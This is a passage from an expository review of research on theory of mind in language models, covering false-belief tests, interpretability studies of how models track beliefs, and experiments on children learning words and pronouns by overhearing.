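A sceptic can accept these high scores and still deny that they have anything to do with minds. The best-known version of this argument concerns a false-belief task about a bag of popcorn. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* recounts Michal Kosinski's finding that GPT-4 solved 75% of a set of such tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. In the popcorn task, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and cannot see inside. Several models correctly predicted that she would believe it contained chocolate.

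Tomer Ullman then made the bag transparent, so Sam could see the popcorn, but the models still predicted that she would believe the label. They seemed to be completing a familiar story without accounting for what she could see. Natalie Shapira and colleagues found similar failures on a wider range of tasks and attributed the earlier successes to shallow rules of thumb.

Sclar and colleagues automated the search for such failures with ExploreToM, a program that can look for plots a particular model gets wrong. GPT-4o's accuracy was as low as 9% on some of the resulting stories. This shows that the model's failures are easy to find, but it doesn't measure how often the model fails on ordinary stories, because the program searched for hard ones.

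Failure on an altered story can have other causes. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation* points out that a model might fail the popcorn story because it doesn't connect transparent plastic with being able to see, which is a fact about materials. James Strachan and colleagues found that people also do worse on altered stories, although models' scores fell further. The wording can also mislead. If a story says that Sam can't smell or taste what is in the bag, a reader may suspect that the detail is there because Sam has to rely on the label.

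Developers can update a commercial model after someone publishes an example that it gets wrong, so later success on that example can be misleading. The same paper calls such updates "training away" a test. The updated model may handle new examples no better than before.

### What reasoning changes

For this reason, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories based on Ullman's principles for *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. They gave 14 of these stories to four reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. They also gave the 14 stories to one of the four, Anthropic's Claude, with its reasoning switched off.

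On ten of the stories, Claude scored 100% with reasoning and 70% without it. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, writes the label "nike shoes" himself, and then reads it. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes. When the researchers asked why, it corrected itself and explained that Jake had just put the toys there. De Haan and colleagues argue that the model could already solve the problem and that reasoning makes it more likely to find the solution the first time.

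Almost every model failed on the other four stories. Two involved transparent containers, as in the popcorn story, and only GPT-5 got partial credit on them. In the other two, an object is on something instead of in it. For example, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. The intended answer is that Adu will go to the suitcase, because he will see the flower as soon as he walks in. Every model failed, and Claude described the story in its reasoning as a classic false-belief task. The researchers suspect that solving it requires picturing the room, but they report no human scores on these stories, and some people might also expect Adu to turn to the chest first.

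The paper also collects benchmark scores that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published in 2025. Two columns come from a reworded version of ToMi, with its stories about moved objects, and the third is the share of *FANToM* sets that a model answered entirely correctly:

| Model | False-belief stories (%) | True-belief stories (%) | Complete *FANToM* sets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (no separate reasoning) | 38.5 | 80.5 | 11.1 |
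| o1-preview | 100.0 | 36.0 | 44.4 |
| o1, high effort | 97.0 | 49.0 | 37.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.0 | 59.5 | 37.9 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5 | 65.5 | 0.0 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5 | 28.5 | 1.9 |

The *FANToM* column supports the argument about robustness. A model gets credit for a set of questions only if all its answers are consistent with one another, and o1-preview completed four times as many sets as GPT-4o. o1-preview still completed only about half as many as people did in 2023, although the two studies may have used different settings. Reasoning alone was not enough, since o3-mini, also a reasoning model, completed almost none.

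The first two columns are harder to reconcile with it. OpenAI's o1-preview was right about every false-belief story but wrong about nearly two thirds of the true-belief ones. A program that always named the first location would score 100% on false beliefs and 0% on true ones, so part of the model's apparent success may come from a tendency to answer as if the character is mistaken. More reasoning made this worse in o3-mini, whose score rose by 37 points on false beliefs and fell by 37 on true ones, leaving the average at 64%. With o1, more reasoning raised the true-belief score from 37% to 49%.

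Whether a model with better scores would be reasoning about minds depends on what "reasoning about minds" means. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation* distinguishes between giving the answers people give and reaching them by the same kind of computation. It compares this to multiplication, where a program can look up products in a stored table instead of multiplying, and will be right until someone tries a pair of numbers that isn't in the table. New stories expose a model that works like this, as the transparent bag did. But a model could also pass them with a larger collection of rules, and no list of stories can cover every situation in which one person knows something another does not. Researchers have to examine the calculations that lead to a model's answer to find out whether it has a separate record of what Sam believes.

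## How models represent beliefs inside, and when this appears in training

A model computes numbers called activations for each token, and each of its layers adds to them in turn. Much of what a layer adds comes from attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. If a model stores what Sam believes about the popcorn, that information must be in the activations before the model answers.

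### Probing, patching and steering

Andreas used a probe to identify who wrote the invented encyclopedia. To probe for beliefs, researchers save a model's activations on many stories and fit a classifier, the probe, to predict something from them, such as whether a character saw an object move. If the probe succeeds on new stories, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it.

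Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information it represents. Researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in a chosen way and save the activations from the first run. During the second run, they replace a small part of the activations, such as the output of one attention head, with the corresponding part from the first. If the answer changes as they predicted, that part carries information that affects the answer. By repeating this for every layer or head, they can locate the information at each stage.

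Steering also changes the activations, but by adding a direction that separates two kinds of prompt rather than copying activations from one prompt. Researchers usually find this direction by subtracting the average activations for one kind from those for the other, then add it while the model processes new input, as Karvonen did with the chess model. A large enough change in any direction will disrupt a model, so careful researchers also test random vectors of the same length.

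### Reading a barista's belief

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) tested Mistral-7B-Instruct, an assistant model, on stories like this one. Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. In one version Noor sees the swap, and in the other she doesn't. After each story came a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk". The researchers recorded the output of every attention head. For each head, they fitted one probe to predict whether the statement was true and another to predict whether the character would believe it.

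A simple classifier could predict whether the statement was true from the activations of many attention heads. For Noor's belief, its accuracy was no better than chance on most heads, but exceeded 80% on a group in the middle layers. Neither the statement nor the sentence about what Noor saw is enough to determine whether Noor believes the statement, because each appears with belief as often as with disbelief. The classifier can't combine the two by itself, so the model must have combined them already.

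Zhu and colleagues then steered the model towards the direction for "the character believes this, but it is false". They did the same with a chat model of similar size from the Chinese company DeepSeek:

| Model | True-belief questions right (%) | False-belief questions right (%) | Both versions of a story right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, unsteered | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral, steered | 85 | 66 | 58 |
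| DeepSeek, unsteered | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek, steered | 63 | 74 | 38 |

Random directions changed almost nothing. In Mistral, steering nearly doubled the share of stories on which the model got both versions right, so it became better at telling the two situations apart. DeepSeek's false-belief score rose just as much, but the share of stories on which it got both versions right hardly changed. Steering mostly made DeepSeek more likely to answer that the character was mistaken, whether or not she was.

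Zhu and colleagues found the direction using questions about beliefs, but it also had some effect on questions about what the character would do next. Applying it to those questions raised Mistral's false-belief score from 30% to 40%.

### Bob's bottle and Carla's cup

These results show that information about beliefs is present in a model and affects its answers, but not how the model arrives at that information. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced the steps in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. In one of their stories, two restaurant workers each fill a container. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains.

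1. In layers 20 to 34, the activations at the names and objects contain a mark for their order in the story. Bob is the first character and Carla the second, and the bottle is the first object and the cup the second.
2. In layers 33 to 38, the activations at the word "coffee" contain copies of the marks "second character" and "second object", alongside a mark of its own, "second drink".
3. The question names Carla and the cup, so the same two marks reach the last token of the prompt. Attention heads match them with the copies at "coffee" and bring back "second drink".
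4. Between layers 52 and 56, heads use "second drink" to find the word itself, and the model answers "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call steps 3 and 4 lookbacks. In a lookback, the model keeps one copy of a label with the information and puts another where the information will be needed. When the two copies match, attention brings the information over. The researchers suggest that training favours this arrangement because a model reads the story before the question, so it can't work out every possible answer in advance but can label what it may need.

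The best evidence comes from patching. The researchers wrote a second story with the characters in reverse order and new drinks, so that Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. They then copied the activations at the last token from this story into the run on the original. When they copied from layers after 56, the answer changed from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories. But when they copied from layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong in both stories. This makes sense if the activations at these layers mean "first drink", because the first drink in the original story is Bob's beer.

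These four steps don't require a notion of belief, and they would work equally well for the question "What did Carla put in the cup?" Perspective matters when the question is what Bob believes about Carla's cup. The prompt tells the model to answer "unknown" if a character has not observed an action, and some versions of the story state whether Bob can observe Carla. In these versions, the researchers found a third lookback. The model gives the sentence about who can see whom its own mark, and between layers 24 and 31 it uses a copy of that mark to bring information about Carla to the question. When the researchers took a sentence saying that a character could not see the other and replaced its activations with those from a sentence saying that the character could, the answer changed from "unknown" to the drink. They are less sure what the lookback fetches, but it is probably the mark for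 the person observed.

The same pattern appeared in a 405-billion-parameter Llama and in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The researchers found a similar sequence in stories from BigToM, the set that includes Noor, although the marks used different directions in the activations. But with three characters, none of the three models could consistently answer questions that depended on who could see whom. The bread thread also has three people, and it contains no statement that Cal cannot see Ana's report.

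### A food truck, a photograph and a list

The right temporoparietal junction, a region of the human brain near the right ear, responds more to stories about false beliefs than to stories about outdated photographs. Many neuroscientists take this as a sign that the brain has machinery specialised for thinking about minds. Outdated photographs are a good comparison because they also represent the world as it used to be, but don't require anyone to believe anything.

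*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) makes a similar comparison inside Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. In one of its belief stories, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away, and then Bob moves it to Juniper Lane. In the true-belief version, she watches him move it. The question in both versions is where Alice would go to find the truck. In the photograph version, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before or after the move, and the question is where the picture shows it.

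The third task is a few lines of Python code with no story. The program makes a list called a, creates b from it, and then changes an item in a. If b is a copy, it keeps the old item, as Alice keeps her old belief, but if b is another name for the same list, it changes too.

Prompts about false beliefs usually have different answers from prompts about true ones, so it is hard to tell whether a head carries the answer or the fact that the belief is out of date. Sahin and colleagues separated the two by pairing prompts with the same answer. In one prompt, the truck moves from Elm to Juniper and Alice misses it. In the other, it moves from Juniper to Elm and she sees it. She goes to Elm in both. If a head's output means "her belief is up to date", copying it from the second prompt into the first should push the model towards Juniper, the wrong answer in both. In other pairs, they changed the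 answer but not whether the belief was up to date.

They patched each of the model's 1,920 heads in turn. The heads that tracked whether the belief had diverged from the world were mostly in layers 29 to 35 of 48, before the heads that retrieved the answer, in layers 36 to 46. Heads' scores for the two roles correlated only weakly, at 0.21. When both the answer and whether the belief matched the world changed, adding each head's two scores predicted the combined effect with a correlation of 0.98.

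The researchers then compared the scores across tasks. A correlation of 1 would mean that every head had the same relative importance in both:

| Tasks compared | Effect of changing divergence | Effect of changing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs and photographs | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Beliefs and Python | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Photographs and Python | 0.85 | 0.72 |

These figures use the raw scores. Setting negative scores to zero, as the researchers also did, changes none of them by more than 0.04. For divergence, beliefs resemble Python lists even more closely than they resemble photographs, which suggests that the model doesn't handle minds separately from everything else.

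Steering experiments showed that the shared heads also carry a partly shared signal. Sahin and colleagues took the 22 heads most specific to divergence in the belief stories and estimated a direction for each head from beliefs, photographs or code. They measured the effect in logits, the scores a model converts into probabilities. A shift of 1 logit between two answers multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

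On the belief stories, the direction from beliefs shifted the model towards the other answer by 20.9 logits. The direction from photographs had a slightly larger effect, at 23.2 logits, and the one from Python had 75% of the effect, at 15.6. Reversing a direction reversed its effect, and shuffling the directions among the heads reduced the effect to less than 1 logit. The directions transferred less well to the other tasks. On photographs, the direction from beliefs had 68% of the effect of the photographs' own direction, and the one from Python had 23%. On Python, the direction from beliefs had 36% of the effect of Python's own direction, and the one from photographs had 39%.

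The divergence signal seems to work partly by directing the later heads to one location or the other. On false-belief stories, the heads that fetch the answer normally gave 11.5% of their attention to the old location and 3.5% to the new one. When the researchers subtracted the signal just before these heads, the new location received most of the attention given to the two. But accuracy fell only from 97% to 94%, and a random direction lowered it as much. Since the model still answered most questions correctly, the answer must also reach the output by other routes. Adding the signal to true-belief stories had a clearer effect, lowering accuracy from 93% to 64%, compared with 86% for a random direction.

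In the stories, the outdated location always comes first, so a head that seems to track divergence might only track which place the story mentions first. The researchers ruled this out in the Python task by writing programs in which the item that gives the answer is in the same position whether b is a copy or not. Patching the divergence heads on these programs had nearly the same effect as before.

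Sahin and colleagues repeated the patching with belief and photograph stories in Gemma-2-27B-it, an assistant model from Google. They again found divergence heads in earlier layers than answer heads, with overlap between the two tasks. They ran the steering experiments only in Qwen.

### Is any of this specific to beliefs?

The model uses the same heads for Python programs, which counts against the idea that it only recalls familiar false-belief stories. But Sahin and colleagues point out that finding general-purpose heads doesn't rule out others used only for beliefs. In their tests, 49 heads had a significant effect on divergence in the belief stories and 19 in the photograph stories, although the threshold was higher for photographs.

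The patching also covered only the last token of each prompt. By then the model has already computed that Alice missed the move, or that a command makes a copy, and it might use different heads at earlier tokens for these two problems. For example, the mark that Prakash and colleagues found is computed earlier, in the sentence about who can see whom. The model could have a belief-specific component at these earlier tokens and still process Alice's memory like any other outdated record in later steps.

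In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) looked for units specialised in reasoning about minds and found some evidence of them. They asked whether models use the same machinery for theory of mind and for pragmatics, the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Across 48 models, average scores on the two kinds of test had a correlation of 0.68. Theory of mind scores also predicted pragmatics scores better than scores on general language tests did.

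The researchers then borrowed a method from brain imaging. They ran 20 models on stories that require reasoning about minds and on control stories that don't, then selected the units in each model whose activity differed most between the two, up to 1% of all units. In one set of materials, the stories were about false beliefs and desires, and the controls included outdated photographs and timetables. When the researchers set the selected units to zero, scores fell on both theory of mind and pragmatics. They fell less when the researchers instead removed the same number of units that had responded about equally to both kinds of story.

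The extra damage was small, however. On the scale of the study's statistical analysis, removing the selected units lowered theory-of-mind scores by 0.25, only 0.06 more than removing the control units, and pragmatics scores by 0.30, only 0.07 more. The selected units did not clearly matter more for pragmatics than for general language tests, and removing them also harmed entity tracking, the ability to track where objects are. Tsvilodub and colleagues call their evidence suggestive.

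Their method selects units by how differently they respond to beliefs and to controls, while Sahin and colleagues measured how much the same heads affect both. A model could contain both kinds of component. The damage to entity tracking still fits the other studies, in which much of what a model does with a character's belief is simply keeping track of objects and where they are.

In a thread, most of the task may be keeping track of who believes what. A model has to recognize that Cal's belief about Ana's yeast is outdated, and also attribute that belief to Cal rather than Ben. Sahin and colleagues did not test whether models attribute beliefs to the right person, since each of their questions concerns one representation that is either outdated or current. As a next step, they suggest stories in which Alice and Bob have different stored locations.

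### From grammar to false beliefs

Researchers can find out when a model began to pass such tests by testing versions saved at different points in its training. Kouwenhoven and colleagues did this with OLMo 2, whose developers at the Allen Institute for AI also published its training data. Kouwenhoven's team checked the data for their 192 test items and found none, so the model could not simply have memorised the answers.

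The 7-billion-parameter version passed 80% on BLiMP, the grammar test, after 0.05% of its pre-training tokens. It began to do better than chance on the false-belief stories after 12.5% of its tokens. The paper's appendix gives somewhat different figures, 25 billion tokens for grammar and at least 300 billion for false beliefs, but grammar still comes first. The grammar score then stayed high, while the false-belief score kept going up and down.

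In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) gave the same stories to versions of OLMo 2 saved during training and to versions of Pythia, an older family trained on roughly a tenth as many tokens. The Pythia models stayed at chance whatever their size, and so did the smallest OLMo 2. Only the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 improved, and only late in pre-training. A model apparently needs both enough capacity and a great deal of text, as one would expect if tracking beliefs only occasionally improves its predictions.

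Rivière and colleagues also tested whether the models could track the facts of the story. They replaced the last sentence with one about the facts, such as "At the end of the story, the shovel was in the", or asked who had moved the shovel. Models generally became good at these questions before they did well on questions about beliefs, and stayed better at them. This order makes sense, because recognizing that a character is wrong about where the shovel is requires knowing where it is.

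### What "thinks" does to the answer

The late improvement on false beliefs came with a strange side effect. Whether the last sentence of a story contains "thinks" or "goes to get" should make no difference to the right answer, but Kouwenhoven and colleagues found large differences at the end of pre-training:

| Story and last sentence | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief, "goes to get" (% right) | 25.0 | 4.2 | 54.2 | 83.3 |
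| False belief, "thinks" (% right) | 29.2 | 56.2 | 93.8 | 97.9 |
| True belief, "goes to get" (% right) | 77.1 | 100.0 | 89.6 | 75.0 |
| True belief, "thinks" (% right) | 75.0 | 68.8 | 18.8 | 35.4 |

The columns give the number of parameters in billions. In the three larger models, "thinks" improves answers about false beliefs but worsens answers about true ones. With "goes to get", the 7-billion-parameter model nearly always names the place where the object really is, much as three-year-olds do. With "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model nearly always names the place where the object used to be, even when the character has just watched it move.

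That model scores 94% on false beliefs with "thinks", so a researcher who ran only that test might conclude that it understood other minds. Averaged over true and false beliefs, it scores 56% with "thinks" and 72% with "goes to get". Its average over all four rows is 64%, although Rivière and colleagues note that it was among the best of the 41 open models that Trott and colleagues tested.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues attribute the effect to how people use "think" and "know". "Know" is factive, meaning that it implies that what follows is true, and "think" is non-factive. If Ben is sure that the yeast has expired and that Cal has heard, he will write "Cal knows the yeast has expired". If he writes "Cal thinks the yeast has expired", readers will suspect that Ben has doubts, because he could have used the stronger verb. People therefore tend to choose "think" when a belief and the facts differ,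 or when they aren't sure of the facts. A model trained on their sentences could learn that the words after "thinks" often describe something untrue. That association gives the right answer when Maxi is mistaken and the wrong one when he has watched his mother move the chocolate.

The researchers tested the effect of the verb by steering the 7-billion-parameter assistant version of OLMo 2. They subtracted the activations for the "goes to get" version of each story from those for the "thinks" version, then averaged the differences, leaving out the story being tested. They called the result a think vector. Adding it to "goes to get" stories made the model better on false beliefs and worse on true ones, as if the sentence had contained "thinks". Subtracting it from "thinks" stories had the opposite effect. However, adding the vector to false-belief stories that already contained "thinks" also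 lowered accuracy.

The steering test supports the claim that information from the verb changes the answer, but it does not show how the model learned the association. Kouwenhoven and colleagues did not count how often "think" introduces a false belief in OLMo 2's training data, although the data are public. They also compared only one mental verb with one phrase about an action, so the vector might represent talk about minds in general. Testing "believes", "assumes" and "knows" would help show whether it does.

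If the explanation is right, models learned something about beliefs from the way people talk about one another. This is a useful clue but a poor substitute for checking who saw what. Later training can strengthen or weaken the clue's influence. Across the 17 models in the study, training to follow instructions reduced the difference in results between the two wordings, and further training for reasoning increased it.

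### The wrong person's belief

Rivière and colleagues found another error, directly relevant to whether a model distinguishes between people. In each story, one character moves the object and so knows where it is. The researchers changed the last sentence to ask about this character, so the right answer was always the new location, whatever the other character had seen.

The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 was the best of the tested models on false beliefs, but its answers about the person who had moved the object depended on whether the other person had been watching. If the other person had missed the move, the model leaned towards the old location for the mover too, even though the mover obviously knew the new one. The word "thinks" also pushed its answers towards the old location.

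The model picked up that someone in the story had outdated information, but did not reliably link this to the right person. In a thread, the same error would be treating Ben as unaware of the expired yeast because Cal had missed Ana's report. A signal like the one in Qwen's divergence heads could produce such errors if a model didn't connect it to a particular character. The researchers measured OLMo 2's answers but not its activations, so it is unknown whether this happens in that model.

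### Where the mechanisms could have come from

All these studies use short texts, mostly stories in which a narrator says who saw what. They do not show that forum text or other conversation built the mechanisms they found. A model could learn to match labels with stored information from any text that introduces several things and refers back to them later. The overlap with Python suggests that programs could also have contributed, since predicting a program often requires knowing whether a variable still has its old value. The OLMo 2 curves show that part of the ability arises during pre-training, but the data for that stage includes web pages, code, academic papers and encyclopedia articles.

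It is uncertain whether the lookbacks and the divergence heads first appear in pretraining or post-training, because the researchers looked for them in assistants. Prakash and colleagues compared some base models with the assistants made from them, but only by their answers. On stories without a sentence about who could see whom, Qwen2.5-14B scored 87% as a base model and 96% as an assistant. With such a sentence, the scores were 43% and 91%. Post-training may have improved how the model handles perspective, or it may only have taught the model to follow the six instructions at the top of the prompt.

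The same tools would work on threads. Researchers could write two versions of the bread thread with the same posts in the same order but different timestamps, so that Cal gives his advice either before Ana reports the date or hours after. They could then patch Qwen's divergence heads from one version to the other and see whether the model's predictions about what Cal knows change.

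## What children learn by overhearing

Children also hear many conversations meant for other people, and psychologists can control what a child hears far more easily than anyone can control a pre-training corpus. They can invent a word, say it either to a child or to another adult while the child looks on, and then test whether the child knows what it means. These experiments help identify what people rely on besides the words when they overhear a conversation. A language model in pre-training doesn't have much of that information, and the experiments can't show what it learns without it.

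### A toma in a bucket

Akhtar, Jipson and Callanan (2001), in *Learning Words through Overhearing*, tested 88 two-year-olds. An experimenter hid four unfamiliar toys, including a wallpaper roller and an oddly shaped yo-yo, in four buckets. Before opening one bucket, she said "Let's find the toma" and two similar sentences. Before opening the others, she said only things like "Let's see what's in here." Over three rounds, the child heard "toma" nine times.

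Half the children played this game with the experimenter. The other half sat a few feet away while she played it with an adult assistant, and she avoided eye contact with these children. Later she put the four toys on a tray and asked each child for the toma. She used a second game to test whether children could learn a verb. In it, she said she was going to "meek" Big Bird and then performed one of four odd actions with him.

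| Age and type of word | Right after direct address | Right after overhearing | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two and a half, object | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 3 |
| Two and a half, action | 8 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 3 |
| Just over two, object | 12 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 4 |
| Just over two, action | 8 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 4 |
| Just over two, action, after the overhearers had tried the props | 8 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 4 |

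When the experimenter said "toma", the toy was still in its bucket, so the children couldn't learn the word by linking it to whatever was in view. They had to realise that she was looking for something and wait to see what it was.

The researchers conclude that children aged two and a half learn equally well from overhearing and from being spoken to directly. The overhearers clearly learned, but groups of 12 are too small to establish that they learned as well as the others. Even if only five overhearers had picked the right toy, compared with ten of the children spoken to directly, a standard two-sided test would not have found a significant difference.

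The younger children also learned the object's name by overhearing, but the results for the verb are unclear. Overhearers who had not yet handled the props did no better than guessing. Of the 16 overhearers who played with the props first, seven performed the right action. But some children also chose that action when the experimenter asked for their favourite game. Once the researchers discounted those children, neither the overhearers nor the children the experimenter had addressed had clearly learned the verb.

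### When the listener looks away

The children in that playroom had little else to attend to, but two-year-olds can learn an object's name by overhearing even with an attractive toy to distract them, as Akhtar found in 2005, according to *Orienting to third-party conversations* (Martínez-Sussmann, Akhtar and colleagues, 2010). In the 2010 studies, the children who learned something new were those who had turned towards the adults' conversation strategically. But in one of the two studies, only the girls learned the new name, and neither girls nor boys learned a new fact about the object.

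The behaviour of the person being spoken to may matter too. Fitch, Lieberman and colleagues, in *Toddlers' Word Learning through Overhearing*, had 20 toddlers, most of them around two, watch one adult show three new objects to a second adult and name one of them. The second adult either looked at the objects and the speaker, or looked down at a clipboard, pretending to take notes and nodding now and then. The toddlers could see the objects equally well in both conditions. Later, 12 of the 20 picked the right object when the second adult had paid attention, compared with seven when she hadn't, which is about what guessing among three objects would produce.

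The researchers compared each result with chance but did not compare the two results with each other, and the evidence for a difference is weak. All the toddlers took both tests. Even if the seven who succeeded with the distracted listener were all among the 12 who succeeded with the attentive one, a two-sided test of the difference would fall just short of significance.

If the effect is real, the toddlers may have been taking the listener's perspective. She couldn't see the object, so she had nothing to connect the word to. This would be an early form of tracking what someone else has and has not taken in. A simpler explanation is that toddlers follow other people's gaze, and hers led them to the clipboard. The researchers checked for general inattention and found that only one child in each condition looked away from the adults during a presentation of the target object.

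In *Active Overhearing*, Foushee and Xu (2016) let children play with six toys while the experimenter sat nearby with a laptop. Her phone rang, and she told a friend, whom the children could not see, about the toys. She used an invented name five times for each unfamiliar toy and mentioned one fact about every toy, such as that her uncle gave it to her. Other children heard the same script as a lesson, with eye contact and demonstrations.

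| Age and type of information | Right after the phone call (%) | Right after the lesson (%) | Expected from guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4½ to 6, words | 43 | 41 | 25 |
| 4½ to 6, facts | 67 | 88 | 17 |
| 3 to 4½, words | 36 | 51 | 33 |
| 3 to 4½, facts | 49 | 71 | 20 |

The older children learned words from the call about as well as from the lesson, although not very well from either. Several said proudly that they had "spied" to find out the answers. The younger ones learned facts from the call but not words, even though they had only three new words to learn and the older children had four. These three-year-olds may have failed where two-year-olds had succeeded with the toma because the call named several things in quick succession and the speaker never held one up.

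Among the older children, those who divided their attention did best. They often looked at the experimenter and tended to be holding the toy she was talking about. Doing only one of these did not help. The younger children followed the call less consistently, and neither habit predicted how much they learned.

### Speech at home

There is less evidence from studies in the home that children learn words by overhearing. Shneidman and colleagues, in *What counts as effective input for word learning?* (2012), counted the words children heard at two and a half and measured their vocabularies a year later. The number of words people said to a child predicted the child's vocabulary. For children who spent time with several people, counting what everyone in the household said to them improved the prediction, but adding the words they overheard did not.

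The laboratory studies made it unusually easy for children to learn by overhearing. Foushee and Srinivasan (2024) point out in *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words* that in most of these studies, a speaker repeats and stresses a single new word in a simple sentence, often while looking or pointing at the object, and little else competes for the child's attention. At home, children may hear hours of talk about people and things they can't see.

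Yet in some communities, most of the speech children hear is addressed to other people. Foushee and Srinivasan cite a study of Tseltal Maya children under three in southern Mexico. In an average hour, these children heard 3.6 minutes of speech addressed to them and 21 minutes addressed to others. Tseltal infants spend most of the day in a sling on their mother's back, so they are present for nearly all her conversations.

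Foushee and Srinivasan tested infants between five and 15 months old who had not begun to walk. Each infant sat on their mother's lap in front of two pictures. The mother, with her eyes closed, repeated a prompt she heard through headphones, such as the Tseltal for "where is the squash?" After hearing the word, infants looked more at the matching picture. Of the 21 infants, 17 looked at a picture more on average when their mother named it than when she named the other. The results resembled those of American infants of similar ages.

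Infants could have learned these nouns from the little speech people addressed to them. The second experiment therefore used four greetings that adults use only with one another, each suited to a particular sex and age. The infants saw two faces, such as an old woman and a young man, and heard one of the greetings. After the greeting, the odds that they were looking at the matching face rose by 30%.

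This result is uncertain. The analysis probably overstates the strength of the evidence because it treats every 20 milliseconds of looking as a separate observation, although an infant's gaze often rests in one place for much longer. On a simpler measure, 11 of 15 infants looked in the expected direction, which is not statistically significant. The greetings are also probably easier to pick out than most overheard words, because they are frequent and loud, and adults say them with a distinctive intonation.

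In *Children Learn Best From Their Peers*, Schick and Stoll (2025) studied children's use of ordinary words. They recorded 12 Shipibo-Konibo children, aged one to four, in the Peruvian Amazon, and compared how often each child used a word with how often the people nearby had used it that day. Speech to the child was a better predictor than speech among others at every age, but speech among others was also a clear predictor from age two. Other children's speech predicted the child's words better than adults' speech did, whether or not it was addressed to the child.

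A correlation within a single day doesn't establish that the children learned the words from what they overheard. If a family spends the morning fishing, everyone will talk about fish, including a child who has known the word for a year. The failure to find a link between overheard speech and later vocabulary is also limited evidence, because two children may hear the same amount of background talk while only one of them listens, and a word count doesn't measure that difference.

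### Learning what "you" means

The word "you" is unusual because children can get evidence about its meaning from overhearing that they can't get from speech addressed to them. A mother calls her child "you" and herself "me". If the child hears these words only when someone is speaking to them, "you" could be another name for the child. Some children make this mistake, calling themselves "you" and other people "me".

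The correct rule depends on roles: "me" is whoever is speaking, and "you" is whoever the speaker is addressing. The mistaken rule is that "you" is the child and "me" is anyone else. The two rules agree on everything people say to the child about themselves or the child:

| Speaker and addressee | Person meant | Correct rule | Mistaken rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother to child | Child | "you" | "you" |
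| Mother to child | Mother | "me" | "me" |
| Mother to father | Father | "you" | "me" |
| Child to mother | Mother | "you" | "me" |
| Child to mother | Child | "me" | "you" |

A learner can't work out which rule is right from speech of the first two kinds, however much of it they hear. Like Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen's ideal language model, the learner needs an example that the two rules predict differently. A mother calling the father "you" is one such example, which the child can only overhear.

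Oshima-Takane (1988), in *Children learn from speech not addressed to them*, studied 18 English-speaking children who were about to learn the pronouns "me" and "you". In one condition, parents said these words to the child while pointing at the person they meant. In the other, the children also saw their parents do this with each other. Only children in the second condition copied the pointing and the words without errors, and some of them were not yet two.

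A second child can listen to the parents and the first child talking, so families provide a natural version of the experiment. In a 1999 message to a mailing list, Oshima-Takane summarised a study of 32 first- and second-born children. The second-borns mastered "me" and "you" earlier, although their language in general was not significantly ahead at 21 or 24 months. Akhtar and colleagues add that these second-borns heard more pronouns in other people's conversations than in speech to them. A general advantage from having an older sibling would not easily explain a lead in pronouns alone.

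Other vocabulary doesn't show the same pattern. The review *Beyond adult speech* compares the ages at which half of first-born and half of later-born children understand particular words. The ages were the same for 137 words, first-borns were earlier on 59, and later-borns were earlier on 48. For most nouns, overhearing a conversation may help children without giving them anything they couldn't get from being spoken to directly.

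### A network that hears its parents talk

In *A connectionist model of the learning of personal pronouns in English*, Shultz, Buckingham and Oshima-Takane (1994) reproduced the effect in small neural networks. The networks learned to produce "me" or "you" from information about who was speaking, who was being spoken to and who was being referred to. Training on speech to others helped them use the pronouns correctly in new situations, while training on speech addressed to the child led to persistent errors.

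*Learning of First, Second, and Third Person Pronouns* (Oshima-Takane, Takane and Takane, 1998) describes a later version that also covers "he" and "she". The speakers are a mother, a father, a child and two other people, each represented by a number. Each network starts with no hidden units (those between its input and its output) and adds one whenever adjusting the existing connections no longer reduces its errors.

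The researchers trained 20 networks only on speech to the child, 20 only on speech between other people, and 20 on a mixture of the two. Training had three phases. The first contained only "me" and "you", the second added "he" and "she", and the third added the child's own turns, with the correct pronoun supplied.

After the first phase, networks trained on speech to the child had learned the mistaken rule of producing "you" for the child and "me" for anyone else. They needed an average of 97 passes through the training examples, compared with 267 for networks trained on overheard speech, because their data allowed a simpler rule.

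The networks trained on overheard speech also made mistakes at first. Some used "you" for people who were only being talked about, because their training had included no example in which the person meant was neither speaking nor listening. Adding "he" and "she" corrected this.

The difference was greatest when the child began to speak. The networks that had received only speech to the child needed another 458 passes on average to learn the child's own turns. Those that had received overheard speech needed 31, and those with the mixture needed 11. Five of these 40 networks needed none, so they could already produce the right pronouns for a speaker whose turns they had never seen. The networks trained on speech to the child eventually learned "me" and "you", but never learned to call the child "she", because no one had spoken about the child to someone else.

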